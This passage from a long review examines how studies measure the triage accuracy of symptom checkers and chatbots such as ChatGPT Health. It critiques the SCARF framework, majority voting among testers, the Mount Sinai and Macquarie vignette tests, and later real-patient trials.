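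The researchers also excluded 77 of the 146 reported events before testing, mostly because the reports lacked detail, but also because some presentations were extremely unusual, such as a headache in someone who turned out to have had a heart attack. They then dropped 93 of the 483 test entries. In 35 of these, from five vignettes, the right triage level depended on details that the vignette lacked. In the other 58, the doctor had left out a symptom or added one. In all 93, the researchers judged the checker's advice appropriate for what the doctor had typed, but a real patient who leaves out a symptom still gets advice for the wrong illness.

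The remaining 390 entries covered 64 cases. The checker's advice was not urgent enough in 25 entries, all from four cases. In two of these cases, the checker never asked a necessary question because of gaps in the software. The other two were about children who were very thirsty or passing a lot of urine. The guidelines call for an assessment within a few hours, but the developers had deliberately extended this to 24 hours for children with no other warning signs.

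Because the errors cluster in this way, the seven entries for one case are close to one observation. The paper's confidence interval for safety, 91% to 96%, was calculated as if the 390 entries were independent. If we count cases instead, the checker was mostly safe in 60 of 64, and the plausible range is about 85% to 98%. The test found specific faults that a developer can fix, which is what reported failures are good for. It had no self-care cases, and 46 of the 64 cases needed immediate care.

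### The SCARF framework

Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, proposed 15 requirements for a common testing standard. The most complete attempt so far is the seven-step Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), which Kopka and Feufel published in January 2026.

1. Define the decision under test and the people who will face it. Sample vignettes from real cases that match those people, with realistic shares of symptoms and urgency levels. Have two panels of doctors rate the cases independently and settle disagreements by discussion, and decide in advance how each possible output maps onto the urgency levels.
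2. Run a first test on some checkers and remove cases with a zero or negative item-total correlation. Cases that no checker solves can also go, unless doctors can solve them and they are clinically plausible. Keep at least 45.
3. Have at least two people enter every case into every checker, following a written protocol and choosing "not sure" where the vignette lacks the information. Combine their results, preferably by majority vote.
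4. Sort the advice into emergency, non-emergency and self-care, and check whether the results change if "urgent within a day" moves to another level. Report how well the people entering the cases agreed, then overall accuracy, accuracy for each level, safety, the tendency to over-triage, and the share of cases for which the checker gave advice. Add the capability comparison score when testing several checkers.
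5. Interpret the results for the decision defined at the start. A developer can then improve the tool and test it again, or move on.
6. Let laypeople use the best tools and measure whether their decisions improve.
7. Run a clinical trial with real patients.

This is a clear improvement on the 2015 method. Its weakest part is the minimum of 45 cases, which Kopka and Feufel say they chose because one person can prepare and enter that many in a reasonable time and because earlier studies had done so. If a third of the cases were emergencies, the estimate of a checker's sensitivity would rest on 15 cases. With a realistic mix, it might rest on two or three, far too few to tell a safe tool from a dangerous one. The realistic shares required in the first step therefore make under-triage harder to measure, unless testers add emergencies and reweight the results, as the German vignettes allow.

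The framework also leaves some questions open, including how to handle chatbots that answer the same input differently each time and how to test unusual presentations.

### What a majority vote hides

Kopka and Feufel illustrate the voting rule with three people who enter the same case. The checker advises two of them to seek emergency care and the third to use self-care, so the evaluator records "emergency". If the case is an emergency, the checker's answer counts as correct, and the results leave out the advice that would have kept the patient at home.

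Suppose a test enters each of 15 emergencies into a symptom checker three times, and one of the three entries for each emergency produces dangerous advice. The checker's sensitivity is 67% if all 45 entries are counted separately, but 100% if each emergency is scored by majority vote.

Unsafe entries would not fall so neatly in practice. If each entry has an independent chance *q* of unsafe advice, a majority of three is unsafe with probability:

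3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

For *q* = 1/3 this comes to 26%. The table compares that rule with two others, assuming that every entry is either unsafe or correct. The middle column uses the rule from the RepVig study, in which Kopka and colleagues had two students enter each case and counted it as solved if either got the right advice. They reasoned that one correct result showed the app could solve the case.

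| Chance that one entry gets unsafe advice | Unsafe by majority of three | Unsafe only if both of two entries are | At least one of three entries unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1% | 27% |
| 33% | 26% | 11% | 70% |

Majority voting among testers proportionally understates small risks the most. With three testers, a true rate of 10% appears as 2.8%, and with five it appears as 0.9%. Each user of a symptom checker enters the symptoms once, so there are no other results to outvote a bad one.

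The framework requires at least two people, but two people who disagree can't settle the answer by majority vote. In a June 2026 talk, Kopka raised the minimum to three. Three people can still get three different answers, as happened in ten of Meczner's 114 cases with free instructions.

In the Swedish test, the checker gave unsafe advice in 6.4% of entries, and the majority result was unsafe in 6.3% of cases, so voting would have hidden almost none of the unsafe advice. The faults were in the software's content, so nearly every doctor who entered those four cases got unsafe advice. Voting is a fair way to look for such faults because it filters out individual testers' mistakes. But it hides faults that appear only when someone describes the illness slightly differently, and El-Osta's figures suggest that this happens most with urgent cases.

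SCARF requires evaluators to report agreement between the people entering the cases, and low agreement would be a warning. But kappa, the agreement statistic, doesn't show whether an outlying result was advice to call an ambulance for a cold or to stay at home with a heart attack. Evaluators who use the vote could also publish the share of all entries for true emergencies that led to less urgent advice, since they will already have collected the data.

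## How well do large language models judge urgency?

In most tests of how well large language models (LLMs) triage, researchers paste whole vignettes into a chatbot. These tests share the general weaknesses of vignettes, and because chatbots answer in prose, someone also has to turn each answer into a triage level.

### Early models

In a 2025 review, Kopka and colleagues pooled the few studies then available. Most tested GPT-3 or GPT-4, the models behind the first versions of ChatGPT. On average, the LLMs correctly judged 66.7% of emergencies, 94.1% of non-emergencies and 10.8% of self-care cases. Laypeople were about as accurate on emergencies and more than three times as accurate on self-care cases.

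The 94.1% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a tool that always advised an ordinary doctor's appointment would score 100% on non-emergencies. The self-care average also comes from only two studies.

The balance between under-triage and over-triage could change quickly between model versions. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a small 2023 study of real emergency department patients, reports that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 15 of 37 patients (41%) and was never too cautious. GPT-4 gave unsafe advice for eight (22%) and was too cautious for one (3%). Ada's symptom checker gave unsafe advice for five. These patients had all gone to hospital, so there was little room for over-triage.

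### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February.

The team wrote 30 scenarios and made two vignettes from each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three doctors set the correct level on a four-step scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They agreed on a single level for 30 of the 60 vignettes, and the other 30 were "edge" cases with two acceptable neighbouring levels.

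The chatbot then received 16 variants of each vignette, for a total of 960 answers. The variants differed in whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the vignette included a misleading remark about how serious the symptoms were. Every prompt instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

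For the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, the errors looked like this:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | not possible | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health, like the early models, was most accurate in the middle of the scale and least accurate at both ends. Across all 480 answers, the same errors amount to 9% under-triage and 25% over-triage, but news reports mostly used the 52% figure.

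The over-triage was mild. None of the people who could have stayed at home were sent to an emergency department, and most were told to book an appointment. The 128 answers cover only four scenarios, and some of the "correct" levels are debatable. According to the study's supplement, 31 of the 83 over-triage errors involved a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids, and 19 involved blood in the urine after exercise. Many doctors would probably not object to an appointment for either.

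ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of its answers to home-care cases when it had test results and 95% when it didn't. People asking a chatbot at home seldom have test results to type in, so their over-triage rate would be closer to 95%, at least for these four complaints.

### Four vignettes, two conditions

The 52% is 33 misses in 64 answers to four vignettes about two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 misses.

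When ChatGPT Health missed an emergency, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations often mentioned the danger signs and then gave reasons not to worry, such as that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. It identified ketoacidosis but called it early or mild. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay treatment in such cases.

According to the published peer-review file, a referee questioned whether four emergency vignettes were enough to support the headline finding. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small but said the failures were unambiguous. They also added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these with the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%,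 but the researchers kept them separate. They concluded that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. That is plausible, but two conditions are weak evidence for a general rule.

In the next round of review, the same referee pointed out that the 16 variants make it look as though the team had tested many cases. If race, sex and obstacles to care barely change the answer, 16 variants of one vignette are closer to one observation than to 16.

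### Remarks that play down the symptoms

Half of the variants included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" or, in some scenarios, a false alarm. In edge cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% of answers without one. Of the four manipulations, only this one had a statistically significant effect.

According to the paper's summary, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and nearly all the shifted advice stayed within the range that the doctors had accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. For ChatGPT Health, then, such remarks affected borderline cases and did not explain the missed emergencies.

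### Suicide-crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues first noticed a problem with the banner in the case of a 27-year-old who reported suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only the symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also listed normal blood test results.

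The researchers added five scenarios about suicidal thoughts to the original two and collected 224 answers. The banner appeared for four of the 14 vignettes. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior researcher Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as inverted because they appeared more reliably for lower-risk patients than for people who said how they intended to harm themselves.

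"Unpredictable" describes these results better than "inverted". In the supplement's combined counts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 (24%) to those with active thoughts but no method, and two of 32 (6%) to those with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. Each group includes only one to three scenarios, so a single scenario can reverse the order. Whatever the order, it is a serious fault that the banner disappears when someone adds a normal blood test, and that finding doesn't depend on how anyone scores triage advice.

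### The Macquarie replication

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney suspected that the test's format had produced much of the under-triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took the 60 published vignettes, using only the basic variant of each (a white man with no misleading remark and no obstacle to care). They ran them through six models: two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered every vignette in four formats, twice in three of them and once in the fourth:

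- the original prompt, word for word;
- the original wording without the instructions about letters, confidence and questions, answered in free text;
- a message rewritten in a patient's voice with the same facts, answered in free text;
- the same patient-style message, answered with one letter.

Two LLMs converted the free-text answers into letters. A physician had checked the rewritten messages, and eight that changed the content or the apparent urgency were replaced.

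Over all 60 vignettes, the format made little difference. The six models' advice was within the accepted range in 81.8% of answers to the original prompt, 80.6% with the instructions removed, 78.7% for patient-style messages answered in free text and 84.4% for those answered with a letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same vignettes. In the patient-style free-text format, about 10% of judgments were under-triage and 12% over-triage.

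Results differed greatly across the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many answers advised something less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Where it gives two numbers, the two LLMs that scored the prose disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient-style, free text | Six models, patient-style, one letter |
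|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

With the original prompt, the six models missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, and all their misses were on one vignette. With the same patient-style messages, the models' under-triage rate was 50% when they could answer in free text, almost exactly ChatGPT Health's rate, and 21% when they had to pick a letter.

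### What the free-text misses said

Every free-text miss was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but most of the answers were more urgent than that label. For ketoacidosis without test results, the advice was typically to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. For asthma without test results, the advice was to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

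The scale has no step for same-day care between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", so a scorer has to round same-day advice up or down. The two scoring LLMs, which were told to ignore contingency plans, often rounded differently. With the instructions removed from the original prompt, the six models gave six answers on the ketoacidosis case without test results. One scorer counted five of the six as misses and the other counted one.

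In 60% of the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a question. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the test scores such answers as final, although they are the first turn of a conversation.

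The paper acknowledges a limit of its format experiments. Each format produced new answers, so the gap between 50% and 21% mixes two effects. A model may give the same advice in both formats but lose points when a scorer reduces it to a letter. Or it may give more urgent advice when it must answer with a single letter and can't attach conditions. The experiments can't separate these effects, so they show that the measured rate depends on the format, but not that the misses were scoring artefacts.

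### Natural wording helped in one study and hurt in the other

The same paper reports an earlier study by the team that had the opposite result. LLMs wrote its 17 scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% in the exam-style format and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages freely. On an asthma case, the letter format caused misses. Three of the models each advised emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in only zero, four and six of 25 when they had to choose a letter. The other two, Anthropic's Claude models, advised it every time in both formats.

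An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural interaction corrects the models' triage. The current version no longer makes that general claim. The first study changed several things at once, including the background instructions and, in some versions, the medical details. Its ketoacidosis patient was also much sicker than Mount Sinai's. The second study is the better test because it kept the facts constant. In that study, patient-style wording with free-text answers did slightly worse than the original prompt.

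### How far the replication answers the original finding

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia. It tested the six models directly, without whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI had built around its product. Those models may be better at triage than GPT-5-mini, the smaller model that ran ChatGPT Health in January. The fall from 52% to 17% can't be an effect of format, because both results came from the same prompt.

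Fraile Navarro and colleagues' main experiment also left out 15 of the 16 variants, so they suggest comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's result on the basic variants alone, where it missed one emergency out of four. That comparison favors ChatGPT Health, because it under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma patient in 15 of 16 variants, and the basic variant was the exception.

A side experiment in the earlier study suggests that the variants can matter a great deal. The team gave two models all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only cases, both clear emergencies by the Mount Sinai standard. GPT-5.2 advised emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 16 answers without a misleading remark, but in only three of 16 with one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the 17% would have been higher if the main experiment had included the remarks.

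The two teams also disagree about whether the asthma patient needs an emergency department. The Mount Sinai doctors decided that the patient does, based on American and British asthma guidelines. In the vignette with test results, the patient's oxygen level is 93–94%, the peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) is 62% of the patient's best, and carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised, which can be an early sign of failing breathing. The physician who co-authored the Macquarie paper and audited its answers did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible answer. If "within 24 to 48 hours" were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's misses would fall from 33 of 64 answers to 5 of 32, or 16%.

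One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn a guideline, but the models' free-text advice to be seen within hours is easier to defend than ChatGPT Health's lettered answer, which would let the same patient wait two days.

Both teams' evidence supports narrower claims than their headlines suggest. The Mount Sinai team showed that in January 2026 a publicly released product repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma that waiting a day or two was fine, but not that the product misses half of all emergencies. The Macquarie team showed that a rate based on four vignettes can triple when only the format changes, and that the 52% should not be applied to chatbots in general. Neither finding establishes that ChatGPT Health was safe.

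### Replies from OpenAI and Mount Sinai

OpenAI raised an objection similar to Macquarie's. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

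A peer reviewer of the Mount Sinai study had raised the same objection and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and having doctors grade the answers. The team kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. It also argued that tidy vignettes are a best case, so real users would probably fare no better. The Macquarie results give this argument some support, since the six models did slightly worse with free-text, patient-style messages, although the scoring may explain part of the difference.

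In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Nadkarni said that ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies but misjudged how long patients could wait in more complicated cases. Researchers could test OpenAI's claim by scripting a patient's answers and letting the chatbot ask questions before it gives its final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important experiment missing from the field.

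### Newer models on the same vignettes

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested newer models on the Mount Sinai vignettes and all their variants. It scored only whether a model sent each case to the emergency department, and left out cases where doctors had accepted either answer. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other cases to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases there.

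The same chatbot had over-triage rates of 10% and 65%. It rarely sent people to hospital needlessly, but often sent them to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. Reporting only one of these rates can make the chatbot look either cautious or lax.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the probability that the patient needed emergency care. They scored the estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. So GPT-5-mini could tell these emergencies from the other cases quite well, and it missed most of the ones it did because its threshold for recommending emergency care was too high. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times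 as bad as a needless referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

A shifted cut-off would normally raise false alarms, so the cut-off can't be the whole explanation. The researchers note that, at the same false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's estimates would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. They suggest ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent cut-off. They couldn't check, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions.

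These results are encouraging, but the emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The vignettes have also been public since February 2026, so the training data for some newer models may include them.

### Tests on new cases

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of the problems in the ChatGPT Health dispute. In July 2026 the researchers put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their ordinary websites and let them answer in prose. Two lung specialists, who didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, scored the advice on a five-step scale that includes "same day". If an answer gave several conditional recommendations, the specialists scored the one that fitted the symptoms in the question.

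Two smaller studies from autumn 2026 also report both under-triage and over-triage. *Large language models for late-life depression* scored 90 answers per chatbot on questions about depression in older people. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* used cases of women phoning about side effects of cancer treatment. The error rates are shares of all answers.

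| Test | Chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Cancer treatment | ChatGPT | 5% | 15% |
| | OpenEvidence | 10% | 20% |

Within each test, the chatbot with fewer misses also had fewer false alarms. Lowering the cut-off for urgency would reduce misses but increase false alarms, so the chatbots with fewer of both were probably better at telling urgent cases from the rest. The rates can't be compared between tests because the tests used different scales, cases and mixes of urgency.

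The models did worse on emergencies, which made up a third of the questions, than on breathing problems overall. Of these 50 questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. Their advice was acceptable for 84%, 72% and 62%, respectively. The remaining 8%, 12% and 16% can't be over-triage, because nothing on the scale is more urgent. Those answers presumably gave no clear advice on when or where to seek care, which would be little better than wrong advice for someone with a collapsed lung.

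Xiao and colleagues also asked every question again several days later. ChatGPT's second answer would have led the patient to a meaningfully different action in 6% of cases, Gemini's in 11% and Grok's in 15%. Studies usually ask each question only once, so they can't detect this variation.

In the cancer study, every chatbot recognised all the cases in the most urgent category, and most errors concerned callers who needed a follow-up within a day or so. Results on crisis care were much weaker. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response to 12 of the 30 depression questions that called for one, Gemini to eight and Doubao to four. This is a different measure from the ChatGPT Health banner, but both results suggest a weakness in crisis care.

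*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares LLMs with doctors on whether a patient can manage at home, needs a clinic visit, or needs tests or a referral. Most of the models were about as accurate as the doctors on the basic cases, but most also recommended unnecessary care more often. Changing how the patient's story was presented often widened this gap. Like the early models, several of the newer ones seem to recommend self-care too rarely.

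### Do the models know when they are wrong?

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was no use for deciding which cases to pass to a nurse, because it was nearly the same for correct answers (79% on average) and wrong ones (76%). The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty.

Newer models may do better. *ELICITED* (2026) tests LLMs on hospital records, using the five-level scale of American emergency departments. It counts an error as severe when a model puts a patient from the two most urgent levels into one of the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer errors of two or more levels than several models that anyone can download and run. Their stated confidence was also lower when they made severe errors, which was not true of some other models.

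### Asking before advising

Many of the messages people send are too short to triage. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) addresses this problem with 500 cases in which the patient reveals the details in up to three steps. At each step the right response is to ask for more information or to advise self-care, an ordinary visit or urgent care. The paper tested 11 models on 269 such steps.

The models often gave advice too early. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, they asked for more information in only 33.5% of the answers where that was the right response. The instruction may have made this worse, since asking a question is not obviously an action. The answer key is also weaker than in the studies above, because GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and the correct labels, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked only those that needed review.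 GPT-5.5 also classified the models' answers.

In one example from the study, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care tips, a long list of symptoms that should prompt a call to 911 and, at the very end, some questions. Hua and colleagues count this as a fault because a dizzy person may not be able to pick out the next step. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see this general kind of conditional answer as a reasonable way to open a conversation. Scoring the text can't show which view is right, because that depends on what people do after reading such an answer.

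## What happens when people use the tools and decide for themselves?

A person describes a symptom, the tool gives advice, and the person decides what to do. Errors can occur at each step. The invented man with the tight chest might not mention that he is sweating, and so get poor advice from a good tool. The tool might misjudge a full description, or he might go back to bed after it tells him to call an ambulance. People can also correct an error, for example by going to hospital even though a chatbot attributed their symptoms to heartburn.

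Studies rarely follow the same people through all three steps of describing their symptoms, getting advice and deciding what to do. Studies in waiting rooms mostly test the description and the advice. Trials with volunteers also include a decision, but it is hypothetical, and call records show only what people did afterwards.

### Three panels at a Swiss emergency centre

In one of the largest tests on real patients, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (*A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, 2024) asked 2,543 adults who had come for care at the hospital in Baden, Switzerland, to answer questions from a checker called SMASS on a tablet. Three panels of doctors then judged its advice.

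- One doctor from panel A read the checker's summary of each patient's answers and marked a range of acceptable triage levels. The advice fell below that range for 210 patients (8.3%) and above it for 450 (17.7%).
- Two doctors on panel B read the 210 cases again. Both agreed that the advice was not urgent enough in 50 of them (2.0% of all patients).
- Five doctors on panel C read those 50 cases together with the hospital's discharge reports, and rated how likely the advice was to endanger the patient's life or health.

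The number of cases counted as hazardous under-triage depends on how many of the five doctors on panel C need to agree that harm was "likely" or "rather likely". The planned test required all five to agree, and no case met it. Meer and colleagues also tried a simple majority, which four cases met (0.16% of patients). In one of these, four doctors thought harm rather likely. In 16 cases, at least one doctor thought harm likely or rather likely.

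The later panels could only lower the under-triage rate, because nobody rechecked the cases that panel A's single doctor had accepted, as with the recordings from the Swiss children's line. Over-triage had no second review, and Meer and colleagues expect that one would reduce it. The fair comparison is between the two figures from panel A, 8.3% and 17.7%.

Panels A and B also worked from what the patient had typed. If the patient left out a symptom, the doctor didn't see it either, and advice that fitted the incomplete description counted as correct. The rates therefore describe the checker's advice and largely leave out mistakes in the patient's description.

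The checker's advice was also cautious. It advised 68% of the patients to get care immediately and another 23% to see a doctor or go to hospital the same day. Only 3% got self-care advice, so it had few chances to miss an emergency. Meer founded and runs the company that makes SMASS, but none of its employees conducted the trial and an independent statistician analysed the data.

In *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, a study at a German emergency department, Ada's app under-triaged 8.9% of 378 patients, close to the Swiss 8.3%. The rate of dangerous errors was very different, however: the researchers considered 5.3% of all cases potentially hazardous. The apps and patients differed, and the Swiss filter may account for much of the gap in dangerous errors. The German study also found an over-triage rate of 57.1%, but according to the researchers,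 much of it arose because their method counted people who were due to see a GP within four hours as over-triaged.

### Four studies, four definitions

The 2026 review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* searched for prospective studies of automated triage with real primary care patients up to November 2025 and found four, all of rule-based tools rather than chatbots. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

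The same terms have different meanings in the four studies. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024) is from Finland, and *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (Chan and colleagues) is from Canada. Verzantvoort and colleagues studied an app in the Netherlands, and Judson and colleagues studied a Covid-19 checker in the United States.

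| Study | Correct level set by | What counted as under-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | A nurse who saw the patient | Any level less urgent than the nurse's | 17.2% of 877 | 29% |
| Canada | Doctors | Missed urgent cases that could have led to harm | 2% of 581 | 27% of hospital patients, 7% of primary care patients |
| Netherlands | A nurse on the telephone | "Don't call a doctor" when the nurse said to call | 11% of 126 | 8% |
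| United States | Whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours | No emergency advice, but the patient went | 2 of the 16 who went | Not reported |

The highest and lowest under-triage rates are close once the definitions match. In the Finnish study, the checker gave 151 patients less urgent advice than the nurse did. Liu and colleagues called only 21 of these errors potentially unsafe, because the nurse thought the case urgent and the checker did not. That is 2.4% of all patients, compared with 1.5% in Canada (9 of 581, which the review rounds up). If the 21 were among the 344 patients the nurse thought needed urgent treatment, the rate among urgent patients is about 6%. An expert group reviewed the 21 cases and found no sign that anyone's safety had suffered, but several of its members had helped develop the checker.

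Over-triage also falls, from 29% to 16% of the Finnish patients, if advice that was only one level too urgent is excluded. Of the 255 patients who got advice that was too urgent, 113 were in that group, which leaves 142.

The American study has a more basic problem, since it treats what patients did as the correct answer. Fifty-three percent of the people the checker sent to emergency care did not go. Some of them probably didn't need to, and others may have ignored good advice. The data don't separate these groups, so a patient's wrong decision looks like wrong advice from the checker.

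The reviewers pooled three of the studies and estimated under-triage at 5.0%, but the plausible range, 0% to 92%, rules out almost nothing. They then rescored all three on a single question, whether the patient needed a professional or could manage alone, and estimated under-triage at 5.9% (range 0.8% to 33%) and over-triage at 9.6% (4.7% to 19%). These estimates are more useful than the headline ranges, though still very uncertain. None of the four studies measured harm or checked whether the errors affected some groups of patients more than others.

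### Patients who have already come in

The Canadian study offers the clearest sign that the setting matters. One symptom checker unnecessarily sent 27% of emergency department patients to hospital, but only 7% of patients in primary care clinics. The study suggests this is because people who go to hospital report more severe symptoms, and the checker responds to what they report.

People at home differ from both groups. Many have minor complaints, and some have serious ones they haven't yet recognised. Studies in waiting rooms don't include people who wrongly decide to stay at home. Participants in these studies have a nurse nearby, so their care doesn't depend on the advice, and in Finland they had a quiet room in which to fill in the form.

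Meer and colleagues argue that a checker that is safe for hospital patients should be safe at home, because hospital patients are, if anything, sicker. They are right that missed emergencies will make up a smaller share of all users at home, where fewer users have emergencies. But the checker could miss a larger share of the emergencies themselves, because an emergency at home may be at an earlier, milder stage and so harder to spot.

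Research on chatbots with real patients has begun in a similar setting. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients who had already booked urgent appointments at an American clinic talked to a chatbot called AMIE before their visit. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom are over 60.

### Ada and ChatGPT as advisers

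In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 German adults without medical training in March 2024. Each read one of 27 vignettes taken from real patients' descriptions and chose emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw the result either Ada or ChatGPT had given for that case, and chose again.

The participants saw only the result screens and did not chat with the tools. The research team had typed in the cases, using the majority result of three entries for Ada. The trial therefore tested the advice and the participants' decisions, but not how well people describe symptoms to a tool.

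| Share choosing the right level | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergencies | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Nearly all of Ada's benefit came from self-care cases, where people had been choosing to see a doctor needlessly. Among people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's answer, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care, while with Ada 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less. ChatGPT made no difference overall, but results got worse on self-care cases and possibly better on emergencies. The emergency percentages are consistent with groups of only 22 people, so the rises of 18 and 23 points could be due to chance.

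The study had no group that reconsidered without advice. However, reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain the improvement with Ada, since the ChatGPT group also reconsidered and did not improve. People using Ada still did slightly worse than Ada alone, which had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in an earlier test. Most people kept their first answer (73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT).

Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed good and bad advice, but their counts are inconsistent. They list 170 Ada users who were wrong at first and then received correct advice, but if 53.2% of the 301 were right at first, only 141 can have been wrong. For ChatGPT they give 38 of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. These numbers can't support their conclusion that wrong advice seldom misleads people, though it may be true.

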